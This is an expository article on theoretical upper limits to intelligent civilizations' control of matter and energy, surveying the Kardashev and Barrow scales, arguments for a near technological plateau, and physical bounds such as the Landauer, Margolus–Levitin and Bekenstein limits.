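# Upper limits on the control of matter and energy by intelligent beings

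## What control over matter and energy means and how it is measured

Control over matter and energy is the ability of intelligent beings to put physical things into states they choose. The upper limit is the most control that any intelligence could achieve, however advanced. Some writers place this limit close to present technology, others place it very far beyond, at a point set by the laws of physics, and others hold that no limit exists in principle.

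Controlling matter and energy is different from having a lot of energy. The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, some twenty trillion times the power that humanity uses, but it does not arrange matter according to a plan. A barrel of oil releases the same energy whether it burns in an open fire or in a power station that supplies a chip factory, but only the factory leaves matter in a specified state. Control is also different from complexity. Building a crystal by placing every atom at a chosen site would take extraordinary control, although the crystal would be a very simple object. A rainforest is highly complex, but nobody arranged it.

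### The Kardashev scale

The best-known measure ranks civilizations by the power they use. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet astrophysicist, proposed it in 1964 while he was estimating how strong a radio transmitter another civilization could build. Ćirković (2015), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, quotes the three original types. Type I had roughly the technology of Earth at the time and used 4 × 10¹² watts, Type II harnessed the output of its own star at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III commanded energy on the scale of its galaxy at 4 × 10³⁷ watts. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested even steps of ten orders of magnitude between the types, with decimals in between. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses the formula that follows from this:

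K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts, so that Types I, II and III correspond to 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts.

The world's total energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts over the year. The logarithm of that wattage is 13.28, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives K = 0.73 for humanity. Because the scale is logarithmic, reaching Type I (K = 1) would still require more than five hundred times humanity's present power. K has risen by about 0.001 a year since 1950, and at that pace humanity would reach Type I in roughly 270 years.

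Ćirković warns against taking the power values literally. Most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun, so a civilization that captured every watt from a star with a hundredth of the Sun's output would score only about 1.86, even though it had done all that its surroundings allowed. He thinks the scale has lasted because it tracks how easily astronomers could detect a civilization. That makes it useful for searching the sky, but it is a flawed measure of control because it counts every watt equally, whatever the power is used for.

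### The Barrow scale

In his 1998 book *Impossibility*, the cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilizations in the opposite direction, by the smallest things they can manipulate. He reasoned that manipulating the large-scale world demands huge amounts of energy, while work at small scales had turned out to require fewer resources. Barrow named the objects at each level but gave no sizes, and Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, later assigned each level a length. The last column below applies Gurses's criterion that a civilization has reached a level once it can set some property of that level's objects to values it has specified.

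| Level | What the civilization manipulates | Length | How humanity meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its own size, by building, mining, joining and breaking solids | 1 m | Ordinary tools and construction |
| II-minus | Genes | 10⁻⁷ m | Recombinant DNA |
| III-minus | Molecules and chemical bonds | 10⁻⁹ m | Step-by-step synthesis of designed molecules |
| IV-minus | Single atoms | 10⁻¹¹ m | Positioning of single atoms, in the laboratory since 1990 |
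| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ m | Control of single nuclear spins, in the laboratory |
| VI-minus | Elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ m | Control of single electron spins, in the laboratory |
| Omega-minus | The structure of space and time | 10⁻³⁵ m | No known operation |

Estimates of humanity's place on this scale differ. Barrow thought that people had only just entered IV-minus and had not reached VI-minus, though he granted them a shaky hold on V-minus because of fission power and nuclear explosions. Ćirković put humanity at about II-minus. Gurses credits it with VI-minus but does not count the reactors that Barrow counted, because a reactor transmutes nuclei in bulk without anyone specifying the state of any individual nucleus. The placings differ because the three define manipulation differently, not because they disagree about what laboratories can do. The stricter reading fits the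 definition of control better, because setting a single spin is an act of control, while a reactor is a source of power.

### Control operations

Neither scale measures how much a civilization can do with its power or its fine tools. Gurses combines the two by counting control operations. A control operation sets one two-valued property of matter to a chosen value, whatever its value was before. A logic gate performs one when it overwrites its output. A ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins in a cell, picks each amino acid from twenty kinds, so it performs log₂ 20, or 4.32, control operations for each one it adds. Heating, mixing, burning and propulsion do not count, because they change matter without setting it to a specified value.

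Setting a property to a chosen value, whatever its value was before, reduces the disorder of that piece of matter, because a property that could have been in either of two states ends up in one. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total disorder, so the disorder of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, normally through heat. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A device that already has a record of the old value can change it without releasing this heat, but it releases the heat later when it clears that record from its memory.

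If a civilization commands a power P and each operation costs it an energy ε, the number of operations it can perform per second is at most

Ω = P / ε

A modern logic gate uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each time it switches, including losses in power stations and cables. If humanity put all its power into such gates, it could perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations per second, but data centres use only 0.7% of the world's energy. Gurses adds an efficiency index, B, to K. B is one tenth of the logarithm of ε₀/ε, where ε is the energy used per operation and ε₀ is the Landauer limit at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background. For humanity's logic gates, B is −0.78 and K + B is −0.05. Published energies for a gate differ by a factor of about a hundred, so B could be anywhere from −0.64 to −0.84.

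A ranking by power leaves out most of the growth in humanity's capacity to compute. Between ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, and the supercomputer El Capitan, the energy per operation fell by 12.7 orders of magnitude, while humanity's total power rose by only 0.8 orders. On the combined index, humanity's capacity to compute rose by 1.35, of which K accounts for 0.08. Gurses also finds that descending the Barrow scale does not lower the minimum energy of an operation, although miniaturization has brought humanity closer to it. Resetting a random bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, whether the bit is the position of a switch or the spin of an electron.

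Ω measures the capacity to impose a specification, but not whether the result is useful. A random pattern and a working machine with the same number of specified bits score equally.

### Why complexity is a harder measure

A count of operations misses how an advanced civilization is organized. Complexity appears to capture this, but there is no agreed way to measure it. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) proposes energy rate density as a measure, meaning the energy that passes through a system per unit of time and mass. His figures, in watts per kilogram, are roughly 0.00001 for the Milky Way, 0.0002 for the Sun, 1 for plants, 300 for modern society and 3,000 for a jet aircraft. The values broadly rise in the order in which the systems appeared. Chaisson prefers energy to information because energy can be measured in the same units everywhere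 and because counts of genetic information give odd results. For example, the human genome has 3.2 billion base pairs while the lungfish genome has about 133 billion, and an apple has more than twice as many genes as a person.

Energy rate density gives odd results too. By Chaisson's figures, a jet aircraft is ten times as complex as the society that builds it. Solis (2023), in *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, would not count an aircraft as a complex system, because it does not organize itself and does nothing its engineers did not expect. He adds that Chaisson's argument is circular because it never tests the measure against other measures of complexity, of which the physicist Seth Lloyd has collected more than forty. Solis also objects that Chaisson often uses the total energy flowing through a system, including waste, so a more efficient system can look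 less complex. Cutting the energy per operation to a tenth would raise a civilization's capacity tenfold by Gurses's count of operations, but could lower its complexity by Chaisson's measure. The count of operations is therefore the better guide to what intelligence can do with matter, whatever the merits of energy flow for describing natural history.

### What a limit could apply to

An upper limit can apply per unit of matter, to power, or to the total over all time, and a high value on one measure need not mean a high value on another. Gurses gives an example of each. A kilogram of matter that stored one bit in every nucleon (proton or neutron) would hold 6 × 10²⁶ bits. If a disputed conjecture is correct, the maximum power of any one system is about 9 × 10⁵¹ watts, which Gurses uses as the top of his scale. If cosmic expansion keeps accelerating as the standard theory predicts, a civilization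 confined to the region that remains within its reach could perform at most about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations in total.

At one bit per atom, the Earth could hold 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits. A Type I civilization working at the Landauer limit at the temperature of the microwave background would need about 11,000 years to write them all once. The mass determines how many bits there are to write, the power determines how fast the civilization can write them, and the total supply of energy and of cold places to dump heat determines how many times it could repeat the process. A civilization could therefore be near one of these limits and far from the others. If it already used each kilogram as fully as possible, it could still acquire more mass. If it doubled its power on a fixed stock of fuel, it would only exhaust the fuel sooner.

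A limit in principle, which follows from the laws of nature, is also different from a limit set by cost, politics or interest. For example, a Type II civilization would need a radiating sphere a little smaller than the Earth's orbit to shed 10²⁶ watts of heat at room temperature. If it ran the sphere at 3 kelvin, each operation could take a hundredth as much energy, but the radius would grow to about a quarter of a light-year. No law of physics forbids such a structure, but its builders might never find it worth the material or want the extra operations. Limits in principle are only as certain as the physics behind them, and physicists have misjudged such limits before. They once thought that gravitational contraction powered the Sun, but fusion supplies a star with more than a hundred times as much energy.

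The Copernican principle, which comes from outside engineering, recurs in the dispute over upper limits. It is the assumption that our place, time and circumstances are typical unless there is evidence that they are special. Ćirković separates a narrow form, which concerns the Earth, the Solar System and the Galaxy, from a broader one, which concerns us as observers and includes our position in time. Arguments about the upper limit use the broader form because they depend on where present humanity stands among all the civilizations that ever exist.

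The other is the Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi: why do we see no sign of other technological civilizations, although the Galaxy is old enough for one to have settled it? Vidal cites estimates that other civilizations, if there are any, would be 1.7 to 8 billion years older than ours, which is ample time to approach any limit. A low limit would help explain why we see nothing, but so would their absence or a lack of interest in building anything we could see.

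## The view that the upper limit lies close to present technology

The lowest estimates put the upper limit only a little above what humanity can already do. People who hold this view expect technology to keep improving for some time, but without another change as large as the arrival of electricity. Most of them came to the view through the Fermi question. If every civilization stalls soon after it learns to build radios and rockets, the Galaxy could contain many that nobody on Earth can see. A low limit explains the lack of visible civilizations only if it stops nearly all of them, so defenders of the view need to show both that humanity is near the limit and that other intelligent beings would face the same one.

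### Fewer useful discoveries left

In *A Less Terrifying Universe*, the astrophysicist Robin Corbet (2025) starts from a principle of "radical mundanity", that the most likely explanation of the silent sky is the dullest one that is physically possible. He supposes that every civilization's technology reaches a plateau, particularly in its use of energy. Other civilizations may be well ahead of Earth, but they have made no leap comparable to harnessing electricity and do not exploit any unknown laws of physics. If civilizations usually last much longer than humans have had advanced technology, almost all of them are on the plateau now. Corbet places the plateau far below Type II and guesses that roughly 100,000 civilizations in the Galaxy have reached it.

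Corbet's main reason is that solving the remaining problems in physics does not look useful, whereas the study of thermodynamics and electromagnetism transformed technology. Physicists still do not know what dark matter is or how to unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, and Corbet expects further problems that nobody has noticed yet. But if dark matter consists of weakly interacting particles, he sees no clear way to build anything with that knowledge. He also doubts that civilizations would want much more power. Controlled fusion should be possible fairly soon, yet energy use per person in the United States has declined since 1979, and a civilization with a stable population may have no strong reason to move up the Kardashev scale. He concludes that large-scale engineering around stars is "impossible or pointless or both".

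These conclusions are very different, because if such engineering is merely pointless, civilizations stop short of what they could do, and the upper limit lies above them. Corbet does not calculate where physics would stop them. His plateau also allows for technology far beyond today's. A civilization that used a millionth of the Sun's output would be far below Type II, but it would command about twenty million times humanity's present power. In his example, civilizations on the plateau send self-replicating probes to other stars at a thousandth of the speed of light, about one and a half times the record for a human spacecraft. They stop after meeting perhaps a hundred other civilizations, because the probes might turn dangerous and further encounters would be dull. Building a machine that could copy itself from raw materials at another star would require far more control over matter than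 humanity has today.

Gelis-Filho, a public policy researcher in Brazil, argues in *Is there a universal limit to technological development?* (2024) that every civilization meets a limit "not much above our current level" of technology. He gives four causes: added social complexity yields less and less new technology, existing technology costs more and more to maintain, scientific theories become too expensive to test, and catastrophes set civilizations back. He took the idea of falling returns from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who used it to explain why past societies collapsed. In Tainter's account, a society adds specialized roles and infrastructure to produce more, but each addition eventually yields less than the one before. The society becomes fragile, and a war, drought or epidemic then brings it down.

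The argument about testing theories is the most original of the four. Gelis-Filho explains it in an interview in Feehly's Space.com article, *Why haven't we found intelligent alien civilizations?* He thinks that the energy needed to test deeper theories rises in jumps, and that every civilization reaches a jump too large for its technology. All civilizations would meet this "uncrossable gap" because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. Feehly illustrates the rising cost of research with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that cost $4.75 billion to build and costs $286 million a year to run, and with ITER, an experimental fusion reactor estimated to cost $18 billion to $20 billion to build. Gelis-Filho also contrasts the century from 1830 to 1930, which brought the theories of evolution, electromagnetism, relativity and quantum mechanics, with the period since then,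 which has not brought a theory that unifies physics.

Most of these causes are practical: high costs, heavy upkeep and disasters could stop a civilization even if no law of nature prevented it from going further. The big experiments also cost little relative to the world economy, which produces more than $100 trillion a year, so $20 billion is about 0.02% of one year's output. The gap in test energies comes closer to a limit in principle, but it would restrict the discovery of new laws, not the use of known ones. Control over matter grew quickly during the decades in which, by Gelis-Filho's account, fundamental physics slowed down. Recombinant DNA, the electronic computer and the positioning of single atoms all came after 1930.

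Feehly points out that the clear detection of an advanced alien civilization would refute the hypothesis, as would a sudden leap in knowledge that let humans spread to other stars.

### Is progress already slowing?

Corbet supports his claim of a plateau with signs that technological change is becoming more modest. He cites a 2023 study by Park, Leahey and Funk, who argued that papers and patents are becoming less disruptive. They count a paper as disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Corbet also points to a slowdown in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and to slower growth in the performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

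The citation measure is hard to interpret because it can fall even when the rate of discovery stays the same, for example if researchers change how they cite or if databases hold incomplete reference lists for older papers. The trends in computing are more reliable, but they measure the pace of progress, not the distance to a limit. A modern logic gate uses about 500,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit at room temperature, so chipmakers may be near the end of what one method can do while physics still allows an enormous improvement. Corbet replies that technology would eventually reach a fundamental limit even if the slowdown is temporary, which may be true but does not show that the limit is near.

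This evidence also describes research done by people. If machines did most of the research, the amount that each human researcher discovers would no longer show how fast knowledge was growing. AI could not move a limit set by the laws of nature, but it could remove one caused by a shortage of researchers or by their cost. Corbet wrote in December 2025 that AI systems appeared far from general intelligence, and that runaway progress in AI, if it happened, would affect the virtual world far more than the physical one. Judgements about AI can go out of date within months, so this remark is weak support for a claim about all future technology.

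In the April 2026 preprint *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich used annual data on world energy use from 1965 to 2024 to test Kardashev's assumption that a civilization's energy use grows by 1% a year. Energy use grew faster than Kardashev assumed, rising from 4.95 to 20.16 terawatts (a terawatt is 10¹² watts). The best-fitting constant rate was 2.01% a year.

A straight line that rises by 0.244 terawatts every year fits the same data equally well. On the straight line, growth has slowed from about 5% a year in the mid-1960s to about 1.2% now, whereas on the exponential curve it has stayed at 2%. If growth of 2% a year continued, humanity would match the Sun's output around the year 3547, but on the straight line this would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

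Gurovich nevertheless describes the growth as "sub-exponential" and concludes that no civilization on a realistic path would reach Type II. The data do not support this, because an exponential curve fits them as well as the line does. Gurovich rules out continued exponential growth on other grounds, mainly that waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable and that growth on finite resources has to level off. The preprint also objects that steady exponential growth cannot produce years such as 2009 and 2020, when energy use fell, but a steadily rising line cannot produce them either.

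The preprint has other weaknesses, some of which Gurovich acknowledges. It follows a single civilization for sixty years and extrapolates over thousands. The stated uncertainty of 0.03 percentage points in the growth rate is too small because the calculation treats the years as independent, although good and bad years tend to cluster. Gurovich also writes in one passage that exponential growth would take about 3,500 years to reach Type II, but 3500 is the approximate calendar year, and the wait is about 1,500 years.

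Even a clear slowdown in energy use would not show that control over matter was near its limit. Most of the growth in humanity's computing capacity since the 1940s has come from greater efficiency rather than more power. Gurovich also thinks that power alone is a poor measure, and proposes dividing world energy use by the Bitcoin network's rate of calculation. The result fell by fourteen orders of magnitude between 2009 and 2024. World energy use changed by only about 30% in that time, so almost all of the fall reflects the growth of Bitcoin mining. The new measure is therefore little evidence of what humanity can do with matter in general.

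### A bell curve through history

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reaches a similar conclusion from the timing of great events. He combined thirteen lists of turning points into 28 milestones, which run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumes that all 28 are equally important, and he defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. The complexity that a milestone adds is then

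ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the importance, the same for every milestone, and ΔT is the time until the next one. For example, one milestone groups nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA at around 1950, and the Internet follows 45 years later. With I set to 1, the milestone of 1950 added 1/45, or 0.022 units. The wheel and writing came about 2,470 years before the next milestone on the list, the age of the Greek city-states and the Buddha, so they added only 0.0004 units. Complexity in this sense is simply the rate at which milestones arrive.

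Modis fitted an exponential curve and a bell curve to these values. The exponential curve represents a technological singularity, in which change accelerates without limit, while the bell curve represents growth that speeds up, peaks and then declines. Each curve predicts when the next milestones will arrive.

| Milestone | Year on the bell curve | Year on the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
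| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The two curves fit the past about equally well, except that the exponential overestimates the most recent value. Modis prefers the bell curve because the exponential predicted five milestones that should have appeared by 2021, and none had. On the bell curve, 50.1% of all the complexity that will ever be added had been added between the Big Bang and about 1990, leaving about the same amount still to come.

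Modis (2025) revised the forecast in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He grouped 128 events since the domestication of fire into 14 milestones, with AI as the latest, dated to 2023, and fitted the bell curve again. In the new fit, complexity still peaks at about the present, and the next milestone should come around 2050 to 2052. Modis had named AI as a candidate for the milestone of 2033, and he acknowledges that it came ten years early. It came fourteen years after the date in the exponential forecast, so its arrival does little to decide between the curves.

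The choice of milestones is a serious problem for this method. People remember recent events better than distant ones, which could by itself make milestones seem to crowd towards the present. Modis partly accepts this, but he argues that people remember the greatest events and are unlikely to have forgotten any since the Renaissance. This matters because the six most recent milestones largely determine his forecast, and the earlier ones all follow an exponential trend. His reply addresses events that people may have forgotten, but not recent ones whose importance they may have overrated. The new data also include 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited.

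Modis also offers a physical reason for the bell shape. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the disorder of the mixture rises throughout, but its complexity peaks halfway through, when the swirls of cream are hard to describe. He proposes that complexity is the rate at which disorder grows, so it must rise and then fall. But the cup of coffee is a closed system, while the Earth receives sunlight and radiates heat into space, and Modis describes the system behind his milestones as open. The coffee example also gives no reason to place the peak in this century rather than billions of years from now.

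His limit is therefore extrapolated from a curve and isn't based on any law or cost that would prevent an intelligent being from doing more. It also concerns something other than control over matter, since the milestones include an asteroid impact and the fall of Rome.

### Growth that outruns innovation

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, do propose a mechanism. They build on a 2007 study of cities by Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use all rise faster than population. For some of these quantities the exponent, written β, is about 1.2, which means that a city with twice the population has about 2.3 times as much. Bettencourt and colleagues described the growth of a city with the equation

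dN/dt = (Y₀/E) N^β − (R/E) N

Here N is the population, Y₀ sets the resources available to a population of a given size, R is what it takes to maintain one person, and E is what it takes to add one. If β is less than 1, growth levels off. If β is greater than 1, the population of a growing city becomes infinite after a finite time. No city has infinite resources, so it collapses before then unless an innovation changes the terms of the equation and starts the process again. The time available before the next crisis is roughly proportional to

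1 / N^(β−1)

so it gets shorter as the population grows.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the Internet is turning the world into one global city that obeys the same equation. Crises would then come faster and faster, until one arrived before the civilization could produce the innovation it needed. They call the resulting collapse "asymptotic burnout". A civilization that understood the danger in time could instead give up growth and aim for stability, which they call a "homeostatic awakening". They cite the protection of the ozone layer, the reduction of nuclear arsenals after the Cold War and the moratorium on whaling as small examples of such a change. In either case the civilization would stop expanding, which would explain why astronomers have not seen a Type III civilization.

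How soon this happens depends heavily on the exponent β. With β at 1.2, the population has to grow 32-fold before the time between crises halves. It would have to grow about 24 million-fold before the required pace of innovation rose from once every thirty years to once a year. With β at 2, a thirtyfold increase would be enough. Wong and Bartlett think that AI might raise the exponent, because machines can interact without the limits of human time and attention, but they call this speculative. They also concede that nobody has evidence for the hypothesis yet, and that a civilization with an exponent between 1 and 2 could in theory continue forever if it met every crisis in time. The equation predicts ever faster population growth, but world population does not seem to follow it. According to Modis, the annual increase peaked in 1997.

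In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) object that a pattern among cities need not hold for a whole civilization. National governments can learn from one another and restrain dangerous growth in ways that a city cannot. The pattern also varies between countries. Crime rises faster than population in the cities of the United States, but in India it rises more slowly, with an exponent of 0.87. Wong and Bartlett cite Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá as cities that failed, but Jackson and Criado-Perez reply that successor societies took over much of their knowledge and resources, and human civilization carried on. Jackson and Criado-Perez do not claim that continued growth is likely. Their argument requires only a reasonable chance that some civilizations manage it, and Wong and Bartlett do not rule out a path to Type III.

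Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, point out that the Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so resource consumption cannot grow exponentially forever. A civilization must either slow its growth or collapse. They suggest that other civilizations face the same choice, and that the slower ones have not had time to fill the Galaxy. This argument limits the pace of growth more than what a civilization can eventually do, and they say that a slowly growing civilization could still colonize space. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) adds that the argument cannot explain why we see no sign of other civilizations if it applies only to some civilizations before they start to settle other stars.

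### From human history to every intelligence

The evidence in all these arguments comes almost entirely from humans. Corbet extends his plateau to other civilizations because any limit on how far science can manipulate the physical world should apply to all of them, whatever their biology. That is correct for a limit in principle, but his evidence that the limit is near consists of citation patterns, computer performance and American energy use, and no law of physics requires another species to repeat those.

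Gelis-Filho's argument about the resources needed for experiments faces the same difficulty. The energy needed to test a theory may be the same everywhere, but whether a civilization would carry out the test depends on how much energy it commands, how long it lasts and how much it cares about the answer. A species that lived for thousands of years, or whose members rarely competed with one another, might accept projects that human governments would cancel. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge a similar problem in their own argument, noting that societies resembling cities may be peculiar to life on Earth and that humans may have tried only a few of a vast range of possible cultures.

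Corbet and Gelis-Filho also use the principle of mediocrity, a form of the Copernican principle, to argue that humanity's situation is probably typical. But the upper limit is the most that any intelligence could achieve, not what a typical one achieves. If even one civilization got past an obstacle, that obstacle would not be the upper limit. If there are 100,000 civilizations, as Corbet guesses, a hundred would get past an obstacle that stopped 99.9% of them.

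A limit close to present technology and without exceptions would have to come from the laws of nature. The best candidate in this literature is waste heat, since all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, and too much heat would make a planet uninhabitable. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, ask whether waste heat sets a universal limit on technological growth. However, waste heat would limit only the power that a civilization uses on its planet, not what it could do elsewhere.

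## The view that known physics sets a distant limit on what matter can be made to do

Physicists have also estimated the upper limit by asking what the laws of nature would prevent even an engineer with unlimited skill, patience and money from doing. By their calculations, this limit is so far above present technology that the plateaus proposed by Corbet and Gelis-Filho would be only temporary.

Sandberg (1999) argues in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that the laws of physics constrain intelligent beings whatever their motives, culture or technology. He treats everything they do, including their economies and art, as information processing, so a limit on information processing limits any civilization. He expects civilizations to move towards these limits, because the parts of a growing civilization compete for energy, materials and memory, and each expansion creates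 new demand.

The best-known calculation is by the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. He derived his limits from the speed of light, Planck's constant, the gravitational constant and Boltzmann's constant, without relying on forecasts of future technology or on past growth. He calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and expects it to break down at some point. The slowdown in chipmaking that Corbet counts as evidence of a plateau therefore does not change Lloyd's limits.

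### Would development run to completion?

A limit in principle does not by itself give any reason to think that anyone will come near it. In his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers such a reason, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He argues that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, civilization will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls having nearly all of these capabilities technological maturity.

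Funding and fashion determine which capabilities come first, but Bostrom thinks they make little difference to which ones are eventually developed. He argues that as instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected technology becomes easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough or someone reaches the same capability by another route.

The conjecture has no timetable, and Bostrom acknowledges that it depends on certain conditions. Research has to continue, so extinction, a permanent collapse or a permanent ban would each prevent completion. A technology could be consistent with physics but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. A civilization could also continue research forever but always decline to develop a particular technology.

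Wong and Bartlett in effect reject the first condition, since they expect civilizations to collapse or give up growth. That might explain why humanity never reaches maturity, but a single civilization that kept growing could still reach it. The word "possible" is a greater weakness, because a device can obey the laws of physics even if there is no way to build it. Lloyd does not guarantee that engineers will ever reach his limits. How far development could go therefore depends on how closely real machines can approach each limit.

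### The Landauer limit and its exception

A memory made of a single gas molecule shows why erasing a bit releases heat. The molecule moves about in a box, the left half of the box stands for 0 and the right half for 1, and nobody knows which half it is in. To reset the memory to 0, someone slowly slides in a piston from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. A gas of one molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume takes the work

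W = kT ln(V / ½V) = kT ln 2

The molecule's energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. This amount of heat is the Landauer limit, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

The physicist Rolf Landauer found an argument that applies to every kind of memory. As Lloyd explains it, the laws of motion always take different starting states to different final states, so if a memory's 0 and 1 are both reset to the same value, the difference between them must persist elsewhere. If it passes into the motion of surrounding molecules, which nobody can track, the disorder of the surroundings rises by at least k ln 2. Gurses cites an experiment in which Bérut and colleagues forced a microscopic bead into one of two energy wells. The more slowly they did this, the closer the measured heat came to the theoretical minimum.

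The relevant temperature is the one at which heat finally leaves the machine, so refrigerating a computer does not help, because pumping the heat out to warm surroundings uses up the energy saved by cooling. Strictly, the second law requires an increase in disorder, not necessarily heat. Vaccaro and Barnett, whom Gurses also cites, showed in theory that a machine could use angular momentum instead of energy to erase information, increasing the disorder in a reservoir of spins.

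A logical step must release kT ln 2 of heat only if it loses information. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann wrongly guessed that every step must. The operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, has no minimum heat, since the input can be worked out from the output. The operation AND loses information because it gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs.

In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only steps that lose no information. One such step, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. The first two bits don't change, so applying the gate again undoes the step. A battery can supply the energy for each step and recover it afterwards.

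Reversible computing still dissipates some energy, because the machine has to erase its errors, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, and because every step loses some energy unless it is very slow. But the exception covers some manufacturing as well as computation. Gurses finds no minimum heat for copying a design into matter that is already in a known state, whereas placing an atom drawn from a vapour must release the full Landauer heat, because the atom could have been anywhere. Given the second law, the Landauer limit is a theorem about removing disorder, so it does not set a minimum energy for every act of thinking or building.

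### How fast matter can change

A second limit concerns speed. In quantum mechanics, two states are fully distinguishable only if some measurement can always tell them apart. Norman Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with an average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least the time

t = h / 4E

to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where h is Planck's constant. One joule therefore permits at most 6 × 10³³ such changes per second.

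The proof, which *Spacetime foam* (2008) reproduces, is short. A quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies Eₙ, each with a weight pₙ, and the weights add up to 1. The overlap between the state at the start and the state after a time t has a real part, the sum of pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ), and an imaginary part, minus the sum of pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ), where ħ is h/2π. For every x from zero upwards,

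cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Setting x to Eₙt/ħ, multiplying by pₙ and adding up the components gives

real part ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × imaginary part

Fully distinguishable states have no overlap, so both parts are zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/4E.

An older theorem by Mandelstam and Tamm gives the same formula with the spread of the energy in place of its average. By itself, this theorem would allow a system with little average energy to change arbitrarily fast, because the spread can be large while the average stays small. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that only a combination of two energy levels reaches either limit exactly. Physicists have produced such states in the laboratory. According to Lloyd, quantum computers that store bits in nuclear spins already flip them at the maximum rate for the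 energy with which each spin interacts with its magnetic field. Their absolute speed is low because that energy is very small.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He combined Einstein's E = mc² with the uncertainty relation between energy and time to get mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. This is exactly a quarter of what the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives for the same mass, but that doesn't show his derivation was sound, since any method that divides the same energy by Planck's constant gives a number of about this size. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation. Sandberg quotes Landauer's remark that the trouble begins when people publish limits they worked out on a napkin over lunch.

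The Margolus–Levitin theorem is secure, but it limits how fast the state of a whole system can change and does not directly limit the rate of useful computing operations. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017), the physicist Stephen Jordan described model systems that can compute arbitrarily fast relative to their energy. He concluded that a true speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. Any figure for the most operations per second is therefore less certain than the theorem.

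The strength of chemical bonds sets a much stricter limit on machines made of molecules. Sandberg notes that above about 10¹⁵ changes per second, each change involves more energy than a chemical bond can withstand, and the machine begins to fall apart.

### How much information fits in a region

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A sphere of radius R that contains an energy E can hold at most

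I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. Sandberg explains why a limit has to exist. If the size and the energy of a region are finite, so is the range of positions and momenta available to whatever is inside. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from dividing that range into ever finer parts, so the number of distinguishable states is finite too. Black holes hold exactly the maximum, as Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, notes.

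For ordinary objects, the Bekenstein bound is extremely generous. By Sandberg's figures it allows 44 bits in a proton and four million in a hydrogen atom, and nobody has any idea how to store that much in either. His estimates for actual materials are much lower:

- DNA uses 32 atoms per bit. The engineer Eric Drexler designed a molecular memory that would need about ten, including the equipment to read it, and could hold roughly 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre.
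- Matter as dense as a white dwarf star could hold up to 10²⁹ bits per cubic centimetre, if builders could arrange nuclei of carbon-12 and carbon-13 to stand for 0 and 1.
- Matter as dense as an atomic nucleus might hold far more, but physicists do not know whether it can keep any stable pattern.

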